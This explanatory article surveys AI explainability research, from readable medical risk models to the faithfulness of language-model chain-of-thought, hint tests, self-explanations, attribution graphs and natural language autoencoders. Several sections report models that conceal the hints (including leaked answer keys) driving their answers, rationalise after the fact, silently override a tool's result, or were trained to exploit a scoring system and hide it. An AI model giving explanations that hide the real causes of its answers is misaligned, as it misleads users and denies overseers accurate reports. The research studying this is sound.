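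The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could have sent some asthma patients home without the intensive care they needed.

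The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it but couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

Caruana and colleagues later trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849), and it too predicted a lower risk for asthma patients. This time a doctor could see the asthma term among the model's 56 terms and delete or redraw it.

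To recognise the error, a reader had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. To explain it, they had to know that doctors treated these patients aggressively and, as Caruana (2017) adds in a later talk, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. They also had to know that hospitals would use the prediction before deciding on treatment. None of this was in the model, so a statistician without medical knowledge might have reported the asthma term as a discovery.

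Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who would rely on test results alone. But reading the model didn't show the true risk for untreated asthma patients either. The data contain too few of them, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical.

Other terms were harder to judge. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but thought this needed further investigation.

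### What users do with a clear model

The people who found the asthma pattern were studying a whole model before anyone used it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, that tested whether a readable model also helps a user who has to decide about a single case.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a model. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Half of each group saw the formula, and the other half saw only the model's output. All the groups saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

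In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. Those who saw the formula with two inputs were clearly the best at predicting the model's prices, so the readable model succeeded on this measure of simulatability. Yet on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed its prices no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. They should have followed them more closely, because the model's prices were on average more accurate than their own.

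The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the model's price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than those who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model. Seeing the formula then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. The harmful effect appeared again in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, but it disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

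Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd apartment. The result for the warning fits this explanation. But the participants were not estate agents, and the models were all weighted sums, so a doctor with a scorecard might do better.

Reading the model helped the researchers themselves, who designed the unusual apartments after noticing the large value it gave to each bathroom. A bank could likewise have specialists read its model in advance and have the software warn officers about unusual applicants.

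### Large models, images and text

A model in a readable form can still be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They discussed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and didn't try to examine the whole model. Those terms are exact parts of the calculation, unlike LIME's approximations, but a doctor who sees only six of them would probably miss another misleading term like the one for asthma.

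Even a simple model is hard to read when it works on images, speech or open-ended text, because the individual inputs have no fixed meaning. A curve showing how the risk of cancer changes with the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist, because the same pixel falls on a rib in one scan and on a lung in another.

Concept bottleneck models put a readable step inside a neural network. One part turns an image into a list of named concepts, and another computes the output from that list. For a shadow on a chest scan, the list might include its size and whether its edge is irregular. If a doctor sees that the edge is smooth, she can correct that entry and get a new prediction. The part that turns pixels into concepts is still a black box, but she can check its results by looking at the scan.

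The named concepts may carry hidden information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the network gives "irregular edge" a value of 0.73. During training, it may have learned to adjust the decimals to encode something else, such as a mark left by the scanner. The doctor would then see a medical reason for a prediction that partly depended on the mark.

Allowing only yes-or-no values for concepts reduces leakage, but in the experiments of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models restricted in this way started out much less accurate than the paper's own and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is benign, especially when the list of concepts is incomplete, and shows that several leaky models respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage.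 This is a good defence of leaky models' accuracy, but it is less help to a doctor who wants the reason for a prediction, because some of that reason is missing from the list of concepts.

Researchers are also trying to make accurate neural networks for tabular data easier to read. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which uses a foundation model to produce the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The readable network in *XNNTab* scored 0.878 on the dataset where logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost scored 0.942.

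These designs suit tasks with a fixed set of inputs or concepts. It is hard to see what list of concepts would cover every question people ask a chatbot, including whether two medicines are safe to take together.

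## What language models say about their own answers

The woman who asked a chatbot about her two medicines can just as easily ask why it gave that answer, and she will get a self-explanation. But a language model produces this explanation the same way it produces all its text, by adding one word or piece of a word at a time to fit the text so far. Nothing in that process checks the explanation against the calculation that produced the answer.

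### Reasoning, summary and justification

Users may see three kinds of text that look like a model's reasons: reasoning written before the answer, a summary of that reasoning, and a justification written after the answer.

Researchers call the reasoning a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might work out that the long side is 13 cm, then add the sides to get 30 cm. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If a model can get the answer straight from the question, its reasoning may be correct and still have played no part. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues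 give the example of a model finding the square root of 144. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, the model still answered 12.

Models probably depend more on their written reasoning when a problem is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well, and other research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A long calculation is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a few sentences about a fact it could have memorised, such as a well-known interaction between two medicines.

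Many products hide the model's reasoning and show the user only a summary. A good summary can be as faithful as the reasoning it condenses, but it can't restore a cause that the reasoning left out. It may also drop causes that the reasoning mentioned, and the user can't check for this because she doesn't have the original.

A model may justify its answer in the same reply or only when the user asks. Either way, the justification comes too late to have influenced the answer. It could still be true, because the model can reread its earlier reasoning and may have learned in training how it tends to behave. But the model may also simply produce the reasons that people usually give for such an answer. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, how it had added two numbers such as 36 and 59. The model described adding digit by digit and carrying the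 one, although evidence from inside the model showed that it had also used something like a memorised table.

### The hint test

No one can look up the true cause of a language model's answer, so researchers plant one, as LIME's developers did with the snow behind the wolves. The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
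3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often its text mentions the hint in those cases.

If a model picks B without a hint and C after a hint for C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Some models change their answers at random, so a careful study has to correct for switches that would have happened without the hint.

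Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the options in their prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two newer models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These figures became the standard evidence that written reasoning is unfaithful.

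*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 exam questions, some at graduate level, first without a hint and then with each of six hints toward a wrong answer. The hints changed more than 10,000 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, was used to classify the reasoning in these cases, and it counted 69.7% as acknowledging that the answer depended on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

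The figures depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second procedure, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the figure for the hint about a professor from 53.9% to 97.3%. If a model mentions the professor but then argues for the answer on other grounds, the phrase search counts the mention, while the stricter judge counts only reasoning that openly relies on the hint. A user who reads "A professor thinks it is C" learns that the opinion was present, but not that the answer would have been B without it.

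### What reaches the final answer

Most chatbot users read the answer but not the reasoning behind it. Young searched the reasoning and the answers for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a wrong hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained a word counted as mentioning the hint, but the answer did not. Both contained such a word in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%.

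The models differed enormously. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. With Qwen3.5-27B, the hint was missing only from the answer in 19.6% of cases. The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint claims | Reasoning that openly relies on the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint words in the reasoning but not in the answer |
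|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| An expert believes this option is right | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| The question's hidden data list this option as the answer | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 79.4% | 62.7% |

The models' reasoning was most open about hints that involved cheating, but the answers often left those hints out.

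Word searches are crude because some of the search terms, including "source" and "sequence", could easily turn up in a science question for unrelated reasons, and a model can refer to a hint in other words. A short answer also isn't presented as a full list of what influenced it. Even so, a gap of almost 60 points is too large for the search terms alone to explain.

Suppose the woman with the two medicines had added that her neighbour, a nurse, thinks they are safe together. The chatbot agrees and gives a reason from pharmacology. She now believes that two independent sources support the combination, but the chatbot may only have followed the nurse. Answers acknowledged an expert's opinion more often than any other hint in the table, which is some reassurance. She can also guard against this by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning the nurse.

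### A replication on thirty models

By the time Young's papers appeared, some researchers thought the hint test was obsolete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests stop working as models improve, because the hints no longer mislead them. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable test of faithful reasoning.

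A 2026 replication tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and every one switched to a wrong hinted option on some questions. Newer Claude models did so less often than those in the 2025 study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely ignored hints that came as a user's opinion but was much more likely to follow hints that looked like leaked grading code.

Models followed hints more often when the hints were right, but all thirty were less open about following them in those cases. The share of switches where the reasoning both mentioned the hint and relied on it was typically 34 percentage points lower for right hints than for wrong ones. The gap was about 21 points when any mention counted. Part of the gap arises because a model that missed a question the first time may solve it unaided on the second try. The gap was 19 points after excluding every question that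 a model ever got right without a hint. Young cites an earlier study by Cornish and Rogers that found a similar pattern in DeepSeek R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

When a model relies on a correct hint without mentioning it, the omission does little immediate harm. It can do harm later if the user concludes that the model can solve such problems on its own and trusts it with one that comes without a hint.

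The DeepSeek R1 results from 2025 did not replicate. In the new test, the model followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, for reasons nobody has identified, and its reasoning looked much more faithful. The choice of judge seems to explain part of the difference in faithfulness. When Claude 3 Opus, a judge from the period of the original study, read the same texts, the faithfulness rate was close to the published 39%. Young reported 74.8% for the same model, using more explicit hints and a different judge. So 39% is not a fixed property of DeepSeek R1, and people should be equally careful about citing 25% for Claude.

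Many of the newest models are harder to test because companies release only summaries of their reasoning. The replication had to use those summaries. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, nobody outside the company can tell whether the full reasoning did.

### Contradictions without hints

Few users put hints about professors or stolen answer keys in their prompts, so the test can't show how often a model's stated reasoning misleads users in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in plain factual questions. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, since a model that answers no to both contradicts itself. They also asked similar pairs of questions comparing dates and places.

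For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 63% of the time. One such reply gave the reason that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another. Either argument might seem acceptable to someone who saw only that one, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and then produced reasons for it.

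Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the difference matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The wording of a question may also change which facts a model retrieves, which could produce some of these contradictions without any rationalising. However, in 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same.

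These rates are low, but they cover only one kind of failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever contradicted itself in this way, yet in the 2025 study it usually failed to mention the hints.

The same researchers found bad reasoning behind correct answers. In one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number *n* for which a certain equation has a solution. It found a solution for *n* = 1, tried a single example for *n* = 2 that failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out all larger values. The final answer was right, but the text contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model labeled that step invalid.

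### Predicting a model from its explanation

The hint test looks for one omission. Mayne and colleagues wanted to measure how much an explanation reveals. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. This is simulatability, and their contribution is to compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

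NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. It is the share of prediction errors that the explanations remove.

Suppose Ana's bank uses a language model to approve or refuse loans. A tester sees that it refused Ana and has to predict its decisions on 100 applications slightly different from hers. The tester gets 70 right, then 79 after reading the model's explanation for refusing Ana. The explanation removed 30% of the tester's errors, a gain of (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. If the score had dropped to 64 instead, the gain would have been −0.20, and the tester would have done better without the explanation.

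The division matters because a good guesser has less room to improve. Going from 95 to 98 correct predictions out of 100 removes 60% of the errors, and so does going from 50 to 80.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned rows from seven public datasets into short descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave. They then asked each model for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. For the predictions, they paired these cases with others from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts, which gave 1,000 pairs per dataset and 7,000 in total.

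Explanations helped for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 extra correct predictions per hundred. It was highest for predictions of diabetes (42.8% on average) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%). The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models were not reliably better. The results held when predictors read the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

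Even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the errors in place. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because a model that doesn't always give the same answer to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved with the explanations.

### Whether a model has special knowledge of itself

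An explanation could help simply because it is a sensible account of how anyone might judge the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
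| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

They take this as evidence that models have some access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is consistent but only 2 to 4 points. Another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, although that model was explaining its own decision. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore about the way capable language models tend to judge such cases. This shared knowledge would not help anyone find an unusual flaw in a particular bank's model.

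### Explanations that misled every predictor

Five language models made each prediction, and Mayne and colleagues counted how often an explanation led all five to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6% to 9% for the most capable ones.

The clearest example from Mayne and colleagues is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom a vehicle should hit. If GPT-5.2 did nothing, four men would die, and if it made the vehicle swerve, four women would die. It chose to do nothing and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the same principle would again have meant doing nothing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The four men died in both versions, and the researchers note that the explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly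 on the same question.

The example is alarming because the explanation sounds principled but hides what looks like a preference about who should die. It was not typical, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. Most failures seem to happen because a complicated judgement is hard to put into words, but a refused applicant is still given the wrong reason.

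Because the predictors were models, the experiment can't show whether a loan officer would notice something they missed or trust a fluent explanation too readily. The five predictors were also less capable than the best models of the time.

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without correctly stating their causes. For example, one that cited renting would help the loan officer predict refusals, even though the bank's model has no feature for housing. Mayne and colleagues reduce this risk by changing only one or two facts at a time, but they draw their cases from real data, in which related facts often change together.

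### Explanations of unusual behaviour

Short descriptions and yes-or-no answers are more typical of a bank's decisions than of a chatbot's conversations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes and other odd behaviour in replies to open-ended requests, mostly from real users. For each behaviour, an investigating model edited the request in several ways and measured which edits made the behaviour more or less common.

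In one case, misleading names caused Gemma-3-27B to make a mistake when explaining a short piece of code. The code had two settings called "max" and "min" and produced whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model usually gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the settings "a" and "b", the model got the range wrong only once in 30 attempts.

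Karvonen and colleagues asked two models to explain their own odd behaviour. The explanations did not help five other models predict which edits would change that behaviour. The researchers then trained the two models on the findings of earlier investigations. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A separate test on two small models found no sign that they had special knowledge of themselves. Each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own.

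The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A decision about a patient described by ten facts has few possible causes, so a sensible explanation will often name the right one, whereas the cause of a strange reply could be almost any phrase in a long conversation. The strongest predictors could also infer much from the conversation itself, which left less for an explanation to add. Ordinary chatbot answers probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since the researchers deliberately selected surprising behaviour. But on this evidence, self-explanations help least with surprising answers, which are the ones users most need explained.

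### Asking the model what would change its answer

A user can also ask a model for a counterfactual explanation of its own output. The advantage is that anyone can test the reply by making the suggested change and running the model again.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models. Each model classified a film review as positive or negative, edited the review as little as possible to try to reverse its verdict, and then classified the edited review without seeing the original. In a second task, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another.

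Success depended mainly on model size. With plain instructions, the smallest model reversed its verdict on 3% of the film reviews, while the largest did so on 94%. Across all the experiments, each doubling of a model's size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. The largest model had only 72 billion parameters, and all ten models belong to older families, so the study can't show whether the trend continues in the best current models.

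A reversal shows that the edit was enough to change the output, which is more than most self-explanations show, but it may not show much about why the model reached its original verdict. One sample edit changes the description of a film from "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Almost any classifier would change its verdict after such an extensive edit, and the user still wouldn't know which of the original words mattered.

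Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the important words first and then edit only those. The edits became smaller and usually more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but they did not consistently reverse the verdict more often. With Qwen2.5-32B on film reviews, the match with people's choices rose from 43% to 60%, while the share of reversed verdicts fell from 92% to 82%, so the instructions made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

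### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

In 2025, Barez and colleagues argued that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model in a trustworthy way. They were responding to the common assumption that chains of thought are a way to interpret a model. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them this way. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

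Their evidence includes the hint tests, the contradictions described above, and cases of silent correction. A model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside them. Other experiments improved models' performance by adding meaningless filler such as dots, which suggests that some of the benefit of written reasoning comes from the extra computation and not from what the words mean.

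A chain of thought is unlikely to be a complete account of how a language model reached its answer. The model carries out many calculations in parallel, and several of them may lead to the same answer. A chain of thought is a single line of text, so it can describe at most a few of them. It may still include the facts a user cares about, since a short account of a complicated process can name the main cause.

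Their standard for faithfulness is also unusually strict. The answer must depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must disclose every relevant cause. The reasoning must also be sound, so a model that accurately reported its own bad reasoning would fail.

Mayne and colleagues apply a less demanding test, asking only whether the explanation gives any useful information about what the model will do. Both sides can be right, because an explanation may improve predictions on average and still omit the decisive cause in a particular case. Their recommendations also differ less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues would keep using chains of thought for communication and object only to treating them as sufficient without further checks. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average gain may not be enough assurance where safety is critical.

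Studies have found serious omissions in many models' explanations of their own answers. Most of this evidence comes from tests with hints planted in the prompt, and a user can't use it to estimate how likely her own explanation is to have such an omission. The evidence that explanations can be faithful comes from realistic cases, but only from simple judgements about a handful of facts. Neither kind of evidence helps a user recognise a misleading explanation when she has only one to read.

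Some researchers reply that faithfulness matters less if the explanation helps the user check the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can compare that explanation with the patient's symptoms, so it is useful as a justification. The woman with the two medicines has no medical training, so she may not be able to tell a sound pharmacological argument from an invented one.

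Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one. If a model writes that a medicine is safe because it is an antibiotic, and the user reads on the packet that it is a blood thinner, she has good reason to distrust the answer. If she finds no mistake, she learns much less, because the real cause of the answer may not be in the text. Even a mistake doesn't prove the answer wrong, since a model can write a false step, correct it without saying so, and still give the right answer.

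## Explanations taken from inside the model

A neural network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between reading a question and writing an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, each layer produces 3,584 activations for every word or piece of a word.

An explanation drawn from a model's activations might avoid the main faults of input scores and self-explanations. Input scores, such as feature attributions and saliency maps, show which inputs mattered, but not what the model did with them. A self-explanation can describe steps, but there is no built-in check that the model followed them. Activations are part of the calculation, and researchers can alter them to see whether the output changes. But a loan officer can't interpret a list of 3,584 numbers until someone translates it, and the translation may be wrong.

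### Attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered short prompts. The model's individual neurons were hard to interpret because many of them do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million internal features. Only a few of these are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas.

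An attribution graph shows which internal features were active for one prompt and how they affected each other as the model produced its answer. Researchers remove the minor features, label the rest by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.

The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers checked it against the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the Texas step, this test could have exposed the error.

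The same method showed that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But the model explained its answer using the school method of carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate process.

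The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active in texts with no visible sum. One was a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model could predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. If asked to explain the citation, the model would probably not mention addition.

These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they uncovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also don't show why the model took information from one word and not another. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

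### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method whose output is ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. Anthropic's researchers train them as follows:

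1. Run the original model on a text and record its activation at one word, in one layer.
2. Give the activation to the verbaliser, which writes a description of it.
3. Give the description, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, which tries to produce the original activation.
4. Measure how far the result is from the original.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a small error.

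Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't train the verbaliser on correct answers. Instead, they rely on the idea that a description must contain a lot of information about an activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. They score this as:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

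A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being readable. In some early experiments, the verbaliser's text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers now begin by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. An NLA therefore starts out imitating another model's guesses, and later training penalises the verbaliser for straying far from how it wrote after this first stage.

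NLAs have revealed things that a model's answers left out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this account. A user who thought 491 was the tool's result would want to know that it wasn't.

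In another case, an early version of the model replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help AI agents find a model's hidden motive. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system and to conceal this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA found the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one.

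### False statements in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same as training continued. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

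The blog post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that in a test on one open-weight model, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text.

Anyone who has the original text can catch these mistakes. A statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check because there is no original to compare it with. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may add inferences that the activation doesn't contain.

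### Whether good reconstruction shows that a description is true

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions are informative. Paraphrasing or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true statements damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy.

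Better evidence comes from changing the model's behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often. A similar edit to a description of a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked about half the time.

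Researchers can also test NLAs on models with a known secret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that conceal a particular word. They gave an NLA the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and its descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. The reconstructor only has to find the right activation. Similarly, a colleague could pick Ana out of the day's applicants from the description "the woman we refused because she moves house too often" and still be wrong about why she was refused.

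*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who trained one natural language autoencoder in the usual way and another that started from deliberately implausible descriptions. The second scored 0.68 on reconstruction, almost as high as the first at 0.70, but only 0.7% of its statements were judged plausible, compared with 7.6% for the first. More encouragingly, when Zhang and Turner planted irrelevant opinions in the starting descriptions, training removed nearly all of them.

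Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "approve" and "refuse" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The score would stay the same, but a loan officer would read the opposite of what was meant. Training that starts from ordinary English makes such a complete swap unlikely, and the proof does not show that real NLAs mislead people in this way.

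The blog post *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that reconstruction can even depend on the wording of a false statement. In its experiment, replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the reconstruction score by 0.219 on average, while changing the general topic and style lowered it by only 0.072. Adding a reward for names and numbers that appeared in the original text made the descriptions more accurate, raising the share of matching names and numbers from 12% to 42%, but the reconstruction score barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. This reward also can't check statements about the model's reasoning, because it only looks for matching words in the text.

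Denamganaï tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions. AI judges stood in for human readers and tried to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of nine. Guessing scores 50, and a perfect judge scores 100. A judge with an NLA description from Qwen2.5-7B scored 86 when the false accounts came from other conversations, but only 62 when they were versions of the true account with one or two facts changed. With a description of the wrong conversation, the judge still scored 56 on the altered accounts, so the right description added only 6 points. A judge who read the conversation itself scored almost 100.

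A second experiment adapted the hint test to see whether descriptions mention the cause of an answer. Sometimes a hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A simple statistical classifier could tell these cases apart using the activations, so the activations contained information about the cause. But the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little about its effect. Both experiments used fairly small models, so a larger model's NLA might do better.

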